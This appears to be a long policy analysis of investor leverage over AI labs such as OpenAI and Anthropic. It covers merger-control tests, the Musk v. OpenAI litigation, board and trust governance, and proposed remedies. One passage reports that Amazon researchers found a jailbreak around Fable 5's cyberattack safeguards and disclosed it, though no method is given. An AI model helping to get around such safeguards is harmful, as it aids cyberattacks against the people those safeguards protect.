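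Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes* reports that the British government has since proposed legislation to narrow the tests for material influence and share of supply. The consultation closed on March 31, 2026. Willkie explains that officials would have to apply each test using a closed list of criteria. Companies could then more easily predict which deals the CMA can review, but officials could examine an unusual kind of influence, such as an investor's ability to hire a lab's staff, only if it fell under one of the listed criteria.

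### The European Union and Germany

The European Commission reviews a deal if it gives one company "decisive influence" over another on a lasting basis. This standard is closer to Britain's de facto control than to material influence, and Willkie observes that many other countries also use the higher standard. The Commission looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. One successful intervention in a crisis would be weak evidence of such control.

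The Commission agreed with the CMA that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was in substance a merger. The deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, but seven member states asked the Commission to examine it. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that member states could not refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the case.

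Germany has a lower standard, "competitively significant influence", which resembles material influence. It can also review deals based on their price when the target earns little, but only if the target has substantial operations in Germany. On November 15, 2023, two days before Altman's dismissal, the German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said that Microsoft had probably had such influence over OpenAI since 2019. The authority could not review the partnership because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft gained that influence. A year later, it considered the Inflection hiring and licensing a merger but could not review it either, because Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

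All three authorities were willing to treat the transfer of a team as a merger. The obstacle in Brussels and Bonn was that Inflection was too small. A successful lab would be less likely to escape merger control for that reason, and OpenAI in late 2023 already had far more customers than Inflection ever did.

### The United States

American law depends more on the form of the deal. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before certain large acquisitions, then wait while officials decide whether to investigate. The duty covers purchases of voting shares and assets above a value that the FTC adjusts each year. It also covers purchases that give the buyer control of an unincorporated business, which normally means a right to at least half of its profits, or at least half of its assets if it closes.

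The duty to give notice under the Act does not cover non-voting shares or notes that convert into them. Amazon and Google could therefore put billions of dollars into Anthropic through these instruments without giving notice. Exchanging them later for voting shares could require notice.

A hire-and-license deal can fall outside the notification rules because officials don't treat a non-exclusive licence as an acquired asset, and employees are not assets under those rules either. An exclusive licence may count as buying an asset, because the seller gives up the right to use the technology or license it to others, which it would keep under a non-exclusive licence.

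A deal that needs no notice can still be illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies can sue after a deal has closed. But they would have to persuade a court that the buyer had acquired an asset. Under the notification rules, officials must disregard arrangements that companies make to avoid giving notice and look at the substance of the deal instead. This rule would help the FTC most if the agency could show that the parties had first planned an ordinary purchase and then changed its form.

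Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies were using these deals to avoid merger review. His statement did not create a new duty to notify, but it may have made lawyers more careful about what their clients write down, since internal messages about avoiding review would be useful evidence.

The American rules would have been hard to apply to Microsoft's hiring offer in November 2023. Microsoft would not have bought any shares, and it already had its licence from OpenAI. It would only have been hiring people, and the law on notification does not distinguish hiring on that scale from ordinary recruitment.

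### Musk v. OpenAI

Merger law is about competition, but OpenAI began as a charity, and charities must use their money for their stated purposes. Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million, sued in August 2024. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and publish its technology openly. He said Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself had breached their duties to him by turning to private profit.

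His main claim against Microsoft, that it aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty, depended on that argument. Under California law, he had to show that the others had breached such a duty, and that Microsoft knew this and gave them substantial help or encouragement. If he had won, he could have asked the court to make Microsoft hand over what it had gained.

#### Why the claim went to trial

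Microsoft and OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial. A judge can do this only if the important facts are not in dispute, and must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the request. In her order of January 15, 2026, published by FindLaw as *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*, she sent most of the case to a jury.

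The judge first had to decide whether Musk could sue at all. The state's attorney general usually enforces charitable trusts, partly because charities would otherwise face lawsuits from anyone who disliked their decisions. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which legally own the money once a donor has paid it in. The judge ruled that a donor who attaches conditions to a gift has a special interest in enforcing them, and that giving through an intermediary did not remove that interest. She left the question of whether Musk had attached such conditions for the trial.

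Microsoft's defence focused on what it knew. Musk had to show that Microsoft had more than a vague suspicion of wrongdoing, but he could do so with circumstantial evidence, and the judge found enough for a jury to consider. Altman had told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott wrote to colleagues that he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew, and that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that its researchers could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge also cited the "effectively owning" notes of October 2020 and the later plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

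Microsoft had evidence on its side too. Nobody had testified that OpenAI told Microsoft of any duty to Musk, and OpenAI had promised in each of its agreements with Microsoft that it was not breaking an obligation to anyone else. The judge thought this contradicted Musk's account without disproving it. Scott's email is the most striking evidence, but he was wondering about the donors' views, which falls well short of knowing that OpenAI had a legal duty and was breaching it.

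The judge dismissed two other claims against Microsoft. Musk had conceded that one could not continue because it depended on a contract claim he had already dropped. She dismissed the other, for unjust enrichment, because he had not shown that Microsoft received any benefit directly from him. She had set aside his competition claims, including one under section 7 of the Clayton Act, for a second phase. These are closer than the charity claims to the questions the CMA examined.

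#### The verdict

In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Neither the jury nor the court decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

The time limits were already in dispute in January. Musk had three years to sue for fraud after he discovered the facts or should have discovered them, so that claim was late if either happened before August 2021. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment that July. In September 2020, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The remark supports the view that Microsoft had gained too much power, but it also suggests that he believed this almost four years before he sued.

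Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change. Altman told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". But OpenAI's representative testified that investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got a share of the remaining returns, and that OpenAI had moved all of the nonprofit's employees and substantially all of its intellectual property into the for-profit company. Musk said he understood this only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. The judge thought a jury could reasonably accept either side's account, and the jury did not accept Musk's.

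On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the decision on timing before a court could consider whether Microsoft was responsible. Even then, he would probably need a new trial, because no jury has decided what conditions he attached to his gifts or what Microsoft knew about them.

### The question outside all of these tests

Suppose a lab's board delays a powerful model because it thinks the model is dangerous, and an investor forces the board to reverse the decision by offering to hire the lab's staff. None of these laws would require an authority or a court to decide whether the investor should have that power.

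In Britain, the CMA could treat the episode as evidence of influence over the lab's policy. If it then found that it had jurisdiction, it would assess the effect on competition. It might even find that the reversal helped competition, because customers would get another product sooner. The CMA allowed Inflection's team to join Microsoft because enough competitors remained, and it could allow a team to move from a nonprofit's supervision to an ordinary company for the same reason. It would have no reason to consider whether anyone at the new employer could stop the work.

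The European Commission would face a further difficulty because the investor had intervened only once and might not have lasting control. American officials might receive no notice, because the investor had bought neither voting shares nor assets. If they did investigate, they would also look for harm to competition.

Charity law applies most directly to the board's decision, because it covers whether an organisation keeps to its purpose. But a claim like Musk's requires that somebody at the charity breached a duty and that an outsider knowingly helped. If directors reinstate a chief executive because they honestly believe the alternative would be worse for the charity's mission, as Toner's testimony suggests some did in 2023, they may have fulfilled their duty. The investor would then have changed the board's decision by changing its alternatives, without helping anyone breach a duty.

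## What this shows about concentration of power in AI development

The events at OpenAI are often the starting point for a broader argument about who controls AI development. The argument has four premises:

1. Frontier development depends on capital and computers that few companies control.
2. That dependence gives those companies leverage over labs.
3. The leverage reaches decisions about safety and a lab's mission, as well as commercial terms.
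4. Nobody can therefore rely on a lab's own board to restrain development against its investors' interests.

Each premise needs its own evidence. For example, an investor might be able to demand better prices from a lab but have no effect on how it tests its models.

### Who controls the capital and the computers

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was almost twice the $69.8 billion it had to pay for purchases and leases over the next 12 months, but only 15% of its total spending commitments. Nearly all of these commitments were for computing and infrastructure. So even a very rich lab must keep earning or raising money to buy capacity that other companies own.

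*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) explains why an advantage in computing power tends to grow. A company with more computing power can build better models, which attract customers whose payments help finance the next generation of models. The article adds that several competing models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. It is a narrative review, so it describes how concentration works without measuring it.

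The premise is weaker for capital than for computing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which all supply chips or computing. Those six companies provided only about a quarter of the combined total. Most of the money came from stock market investors, who don't supply computing and so can't withhold it.

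Anthropic had plenty of money even before the sale. By June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. But a new lab without revenue could not raise such sums from the public, and OpenAI had no comparable alternative when it turned to Microsoft in 2019. Selling shares to the public also doesn't make Anthropic independent of its suppliers, because it will spend much of the money with them.

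### Leverage in both directions

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the clearest evidence that a lab's dependence on an investor gives the investor leverage, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent before a deadline. Britain's competition authority also found that controlling OpenAI's computing had let Microsoft put significant pressure on the lab.

Investors can also attach conditions to future payments. The further $20 billion that Amazon may invest in Anthropic depends on milestones, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, a fund manager's account. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's quarterly report, states that $15 billion of this had yet to be invested by July. Amazon had therefore probably paid $5 billion, which would explain why its figure for its total investment is higher than the one in press reports.

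The pressure such a condition creates depends on the milestone. A revenue target gives a lab a reason to release products sooner, even if some directors would prefer to wait. A target for installing new chips has less effect on what the lab does with its models.

Labs also have leverage over their investors. Nadella testified that Microsoft's decision to put another $10 billion into OpenAI was a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. That left it with less to fall back on if OpenAI became difficult to work with. Nadella had this kind of dependence in mind when he worried that Microsoft would end up like IBM.

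In the bargaining model used earlier, the lab gets 65 of the 100 units if its outside option is worth 40 and the investor's is worth 10. If the investor neglects its own research to support the lab, and the investor's outside option falls to zero, the lab gets 70, so the investor's money has strengthened the lab in negotiations with the investor.

OpenAI used its stronger position in April 2026, when it ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft had considered suing over OpenAI's agreement with Amazon but chose to negotiate, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", said a person familiar with Microsoft's position, citing the guaranteed revenue and the end of the AGI clause. A source close to Microsoft has a reason to present a concession as a good bargain,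 but Microsoft did get something valuable.

OpenAI also said it had begun winding down the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products, a point the companies' announcements had left unclear. Microsoft's licence will therefore protect it less if the partnership fails. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are now capped at $38 billion, according to The Information, as cited by GeekWire.

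These concessions came after OpenAI had found new investors and suppliers, which supports a limited form of the premise. A lab that depends on one company gives that company a lot of leverage, but the lab can reduce its dependence by becoming valuable enough to attract others.

Anthropic has similar leverage. It buys more of Amazon's Trainium chips than any other customer, according to *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon recorded a gain of $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, AllMind reports. At Anthropic's listing price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion. Either company would lose a great deal by seriously damaging the lab.

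This makes an extreme threat, such as cutting off Anthropic's access to computers, hard to believe, but it does less to prevent smaller forms of pressure. An investor could give another customer priority for new chips, or insist on discussing a product launch, without risking much of its stake.

### Whether the leverage reaches safety and mission

Two episodes at OpenAI support the third premise, because in both an investor's bargaining position affected something that mattered to the nonprofit's mission. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire the staff changed how the directors weighed that mission. OpenAI also gave up the AGI clause in negotiations that were mostly about commercial terms.

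However, Microsoft's stated aims in 2023 were commercial and centred on continuity. Wanting OpenAI to continue under its former chief executive is different from wanting it to skip a safety test. Evidence that Microsoft pressed OpenAI to drop a test or release a model early would support the premise more directly than the messages about the board do.

Even an investor that does not oppose safety and only wants continuity can defeat a decision made for safety reasons by offering to employ the lab's team elsewhere.

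Musk argued that Microsoft had protected its own interests rather than OpenAI's mission. Nadella replied that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world" and given millions of people access to AI tools. The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI had become very valuable, but under cross-examination Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source technology that it had produced.

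#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether investors could get Anthropic to change its position on a question of principle. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow every lawful use of their models, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop the military and its suppliers from using Anthropic's models. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it included the same two limits.

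Some of Anthropic's investors wanted it to settle its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other major investors. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors complained that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials instead of cultivating them.

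The investors told Anthropic that they still supported it, and Reuters did not report that any of them threatened to withhold money or computing. Anthropic kept both limits despite the threat. A federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, AllMind reports. In October, though, Anthropic was asking a full appeals court in Washington to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on the designation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

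Investors tried to influence how Anthropic handled a decision close to its mission, but they did not get it to abandon its position. The case is a fairly weak test of their leverage, because they seem to have relied on persuasion. The decision was also about how customers could use a model, and did not require Anthropic to delay or stop developing anything.

#### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Three months later, an investor's action helped take Anthropic's best models off the market. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. On June 11, Jassy mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

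The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. It then barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic considered this effectively a ban and withdrew its most powerful models, according to Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. She writes that the episode began "almost by accident". Her account of the calls comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to make the company's part look innocent, but they also said that Jassy was worried about every lab's models.

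In this case Amazon's action led to more restriction, although the argument's conclusion assumes that investors will resist it. Amazon's influence came from its technical knowledge of the model and its chief executive's access to the government, not from bargaining with Anthropic or threatening it. An investor can therefore affect decisions about safety in either direction, and can do so through government officials as well as through the lab's board.

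### Whether a board can hold out

The reversal of Altman's dismissal is strong evidence that a board's legal authority alone is not enough.

It is less clear that investors were the main obstacle. If OpenAI's employees had supported the directors, Microsoft would have had almost nobody to hire, and its subsidiary would have been no threat. The employees' revolt did not depend on Microsoft's offer in the same way, so it was more essential to the reversal. Altman also had no controlling stake, and his power came largely from people who were, or said they were, willing to follow him.

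The staff's power can also support restraint. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not give in to the Trump administration without alienating a core group of employees and customers who admired his stance. Anthropic's employees might have left if the company had abandoned its position, whereas OpenAI's threatened to leave unless the board reversed its decision. Whether a lab shows restraint may depend as much on its researchers' support as on who sits on its board.

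In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the chief executive was the one who refused, so the dispute does not show what the board could do against management. A closer test would be if the directors decided to delay a model that both the founders and the investors wanted to release. No such conflict at Anthropic is publicly known.

On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi concluded from the company's listing documents that it would slow the general pace of development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic could hold both positions by delaying individual models it considered unsafe while otherwise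 keeping up with its competitors, but the positions could conflict if keeping up required it to release models before it was confident they were safe.

The fourth premise is therefore a sound warning against relying on a board's legal powers, but it would be too strong as a prediction that boards always give in. OpenAI's directors had prepared badly and explained little, so their one failure is limited evidence about a board that has its staff's support.

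### One dominant investor or several

In 2023, OpenAI bought all of its computing from one large investor. Anthropic has spread its purchases much more widely. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. Google's share is $111 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $31 billion. None of these three investors accounts for more than about a quarter of the total.

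If Amazon withdrew its computers, Anthropic would lose a lot of capacity but could keep operating, and Google would have a reason to help in exchange for more business. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that deliberately using more than one supplier gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has. He also distinguishes capacity a lab has contracted from capacity that is already running. A second supplier is of little immediate help if its data centres are full or unfinished.

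Competition between investors protects a lab best where their interests conflict. Amazon and Google each want Anthropic's models on their own cloud, so neither is likely to help the other obtain exclusive rights. But both gain when Anthropic's revenue grows, and both have large businesses that a dispute with the government could hurt. If Anthropic's board wanted to give up several years of revenue for safety, both might well object together.

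The Pentagon dispute somewhat supports this distinction. Several investors with otherwise different interests wanted Anthropic to calm the conflict. Albergotti reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Other investors said nothing in public, although one told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for silence. But an industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern about the possible designation, without naming Anthropic.

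Having several investors also gives more companies a chance to harm the lab. Amazon supplied only part of Anthropic's computing power and had no vote, but Jassy's call set off the government's action against Fable 5. Google's investment and computing power could not protect Anthropic from that. Anthropic is better placed than OpenAI was in 2023 to handle demands from a single supplier, but its advantage is much smaller if its investors agree with each other or if one of them involves the state.

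### Influence without ownership

Researchers have studied this kind of influence beyond the frontier labs. In a 2024 report on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Cecilia Rikap called it "control beyond ownership" and gave cloud credits as one example. Cloud companies offer start-ups these credits for free or discounted computing. A start-up then builds its product on the cloud company's systems and may find it expensive to move.

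*Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counts the investments by five large technology companies recorded through 2024 in PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals. Google made 5,899, Microsoft 2,246, Amazon 1,096, Meta 267 and Apple 48. Google's acquisitions fell from 39 in 2014 to 3 in 2024, while its investments grew to 743 in 2022 and stayed above 600 a year afterwards. The paper argues that competition authorities miss this network of investments because they look mainly at acquisitions.

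The count includes very different kinds of deal. PitchBook records grants and places in start-up programmes as investments, even if Google receives no shares. One programme, Google for Startups, accounts for 57.8% of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024. A small company that received advice and free computing therefore counts as much as a lab that received billions of dollars.

Blankertz and colleagues say that support can lead to loyalty and data sharing, and that the network gives Google an opportunity to influence its members. They did not measure whether the recipients changed any decision to please Google. The number of deals an investor makes is also a poor guide to its influence over a particular lab. Microsoft made far fewer investments than Google, but its partnership with OpenAI is the best-documented case of an investor's influence over a frontier lab.

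Marciniak offers a more useful way to judge a single relationship. He writes about private companies whose decisions work like public rules, and he thinks the risk is greatest when four conditions occur together: the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed effectively. He had users, workers and the public in mind, but the conditions also fit a lab and its supplier.

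OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft in 2023 met at least three of these conditions. OpenAI could not quickly replace Azure, the contracts were mostly secret, and the British authority later decided that it had no power to review the partnership. By late 2026, OpenAI had other suppliers and a lawsuit had made many of the contracts' terms public. Microsoft still had a large stake in OpenAI, but much less of the power that worries Marciniak.

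### Investors, labs and leaders

"Concentration of power" can refer to power held by the companies that finance and supply AI, the labs that build it or the people who run the labs. A change that spreads power within one group can concentrate it in another.

Each lab now has more large investors than OpenAI had in 2023, but the labs often share the same ones. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have each invested or agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs therefore depend less on any one investor, while a few investors have an interest in more of the industry.

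In November 2023, OpenAI's directors faced a choice between different kinds of concentration of power. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, a large investor would also have become a leading lab. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which might have made the combined lab less dependent on Microsoft but would have put two leading labs under one chief executive. Altman's return kept the labs separate and showed how much depended on him.

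Anthropic has given its founders formal power that Altman did not have. The company's filing shows that its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority is enough, four people can outvote all the other shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the share does not let the founders choose them. However, thezvi interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

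The arrangement makes it very hard for an investor to take over the company through its shares. It may also make it difficult for the directors to restrain the founders, especially if employees support them, as OpenAI's employees supported Altman. If fewer than three founders remained in the group for 90 consecutive days, the founders' control would end, with a transition of 450 days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Five of the seven would have to leave before that process could begin.

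## Remedies that have been proposed

Microsoft had several kinds of power over OpenAI in November 2023, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. For example, a rule about board seats would not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, and a second cloud supplier would not have taken away Microsoft's licence.

The table lists the main remedies and what each would weaken. Remedies marked "inference" follow from the events at OpenAI rather than from a named proposal.

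| Remedy | What it would weaken | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Investors' influence on the board | Condition set by California |
| Conflict rules for investors' candidates | Investors' influence on the board | Inference |
| A separate trust that elects directors | Investors' influence on the board | In use at Anthropic |
| Pausing the licence after a dispute | The value of the lab's technology to the investor | Inference |
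| Limits on hiring the lab's staff | The investor's job offers | Inference |
| Several cloud suppliers | The threat to withhold computing | In use at both labs |
| Equity that depends less on one leader | Employees' reasons to follow a leader out | Inference |
| Protected ways to raise concerns | Leaders' control over what directors hear | California law, extended here by inference |
| Advance notice of hire-and-license deals | The speed of a mass hiring | Senators' criticism, with details by inference |
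| Disclosure of partnership terms | Secret rights | Transparency proposed by Marciniak, with details by inference |
| Separating cloud supply from model development | The investor's ability to continue the lab's work | Proposed by legal scholars |
| External safety rules | The loss of oversight when staff move | California law, extended here by inference |

### Independent directors and investors' candidates

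OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General requires most directors of its public benefit corporation to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides who meets this standard.

More independent directors would probably not have changed the outcome in 2023. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman did not work for OpenAI. Because they were independent, they could act without Microsoft's approval, but they had no way to keep the staff from leaving. The main drawback of independent directors is that they depend on insiders for information, and these directors relied heavily on what Sutskever and Murati had supplied.

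The agreement also calls for conflict-of-interest policies and a nominating committee of independent directors. It does not cover what happens when an investor proposes a director or objects to one. A stricter rule could require investors to send names and objections to the committee in writing and state any commercial interest in the choice. It could also bar an executive who is negotiating his own return from consulting investors about the people who will supervise him.

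Under such a rule, Altman could not have texted Nadella to ask whether a candidate was acceptable. The directors would have learned that Microsoft objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to its competitors. They might have agreed, since a director close to Google could have been a problem for OpenAI too. But Altman would probably still have returned. According to the British competition authority, the old directors had agreed in principle to his return before Microsoft gave its views on the new board. The rule would also slow appointments, which is a serious drawback when employees are threatening to leave within days.

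### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given a separate body the power to elect directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. They must use their powers to ensure that the company balances shareholders' interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic expects them to concentrate on extreme events, such as catastrophic risks from a future model, and to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone.

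Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although Anthropic says they consult the company first. Investors have no vote, so Amazon or Google could not appoint a sympathetic trustee. Anthropic has more opportunity than its investors to influence the choice.

The trust's independence doesn't guarantee that its members know much about AI safety. Two of the first five, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, had left by the spring of 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the trust for not yet replacing its two AI safety experts. In 2026, thezvi still thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

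#### Which directors it elects

The trust has a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove directors. Its appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined, according to Anthropic. But the listing documents show that this majority is less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains how the company fills the seven seats:

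| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| One | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |
| Three | Other shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders |

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee, which must also consent before the trust can remove the seventh director. Anthropic has put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require the committee's members to be independent, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic can use an exemption because the trust controls the board. If the trust and the founders disagreed about the seventh seat and it stayed empty, each side would have chosen three directors.

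The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

#### How shareholders can change it

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and provided several ways to amend it. The trustees can agree on changes with the board or with the other shareholders. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust becomes more powerful, but Anthropic's description gives no percentages.

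Outside readers have disagreed about how much protection this gives the trust. Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the company's charter before its listing and tentatively concluded that Anthropic could not take power from the trust while the Class T share existed. That reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of the supermajority rule, which is better evidence of what the company intended.

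Amazon and Google apparently cannot use the supermajority rule against the trust. According to a press report quoted in the LessWrong critique, their shares carry no votes and would not count towards the total.

On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters. Each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. If the founders' 50.1% also counts in a vote on the trust, outside shareholders cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders.

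Anthropic has protected the trust from its large investors but given its employees a formal vote. In 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board.

#### Whether a trust would have helped OpenAI

After OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

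A trust could have helped OpenAI's directors in one respect. In 2023, they came under pressure to resign and had to choose their own successors. If trustees had made those appointments, the staff could have forced out the directors without gaining a more sympathetic board. Altman and Microsoft's executives would have had to persuade a second group, who had not dismissed Altman and might have explained the decision better.

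But the staff could have kept threatening to leave until the trustees gave in too. Like a board, a trust cannot stop people from resigning, so Israel answered too confidently.

The arrangement also slows decisions. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that getting the agreement of the trust or its directors could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

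### Pausing the licence

Microsoft's job offer threatened the board more because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. A future licence could narrow during a dispute over who runs the lab. The investor would keep serving its existing customers with the lab's current models, but for a year it could not use the lab's code or research to develop new models.

The contract would need to define clearly what triggers the pause. For example, the pause might begin if the board dismissed the chief executive and the investor hired more than a tenth of the research staff within 90 days. Without a clear definition, a lab could invent a dispute to escape a contract it regretted.

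The earlier bargaining example suggests how much a pause might help. When the staff would join the investor, the lab's outside option was worth 5 and the investor's 50, so the lab got 27.5 of the 100 units at stake. If the pause cut the investor's option to 25, the two sides would have 70 units left to divide equally, and the lab would get 5 + 35 = 40.

A pause might also have made OpenAI's directors more willing to hold out. In the earlier example, they gave in if they thought the chance of a mass exit, q, was above 62.5%. Suppose the pause slowed the work enough that they valued losing the staff to the investor at 4 instead of 2. Holding out would then be worth 10 − 6q, compared with 5 for taking Altman back, so they would give in only if q was above 83%.

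These numbers are invented. A pause might have had less effect on directors who expected the employees to rebuild the technology quickly. The investor would also still have copies of the code and weights, so the lab might have to ask a court to enforce the pause.

The closest precedent for pausing an investor's licence during a dispute is the former AGI clause, which limited Microsoft's rights after a technical milestone rather than a dispute. OpenAI has also begun winding down its transfers of research to Microsoft. A permanently narrower licence would be easier to enforce than a pause, because the investor would never receive the most sensitive material. Under either remedy, an investor will pay less for a licence it may be unable to use when it most needs it.

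### Limits on hiring

An investment contract could stop the investor from recruiting the lab's employees for some time after a dispute. Such a term would have directly addressed Microsoft's offer. The staff could still have resigned, but they would have needed other employers, who might have split up the team and would not have had Microsoft's licence.

Much of the harm from a hiring limit would fall on employees. In the earlier example, leaving was worth 8 to an employee with a matching offer and 4 to one without it. A hiring limit takes the matching offer away from everyone, including someone who wants to quit because the lab has become reckless. It can also reduce the pay of people who stay, because the lab no longer has to compete for them with one of the richest employers in the industry.

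American competition law restricts these agreements for the same reason. Companies that agree not to hire each other's workers limit competition for labour, much as price-fixing limits competition for customers. In 2010, the Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's employees, and the companies settled. Courts may allow a narrow limit if a legitimate partnership reasonably needs it, such as one covering employees who share confidential work with the investor. A ban covering the lab's whole staff would be hard to justify.

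Another obstacle is that California law strongly disfavours non-compete agreements. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a state appeals court refused to enforce a clause that barred a client from hiring a consultancy's employees, even those who had never worked for that client. The court left open whether a narrower clause might be valid, so a limit on hiring a few people in sensitive jobs has a better chance of being enforced than one designed to prevent a mass exit.

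Pausing the licence is therefore the more promising of these two remedies. It would let employees take any job they liked but make it harder for the investor to combine them with the lab's technology. Employees might still lose some money, because an investor that couldn't use the technology would have less reason to match their pay.

### Several cloud suppliers

Both labs now use several cloud companies, so a threat to withhold computing is less serious. But moving work is expensive, and a lab may lose the discounts that a supplier offers its largest customers.

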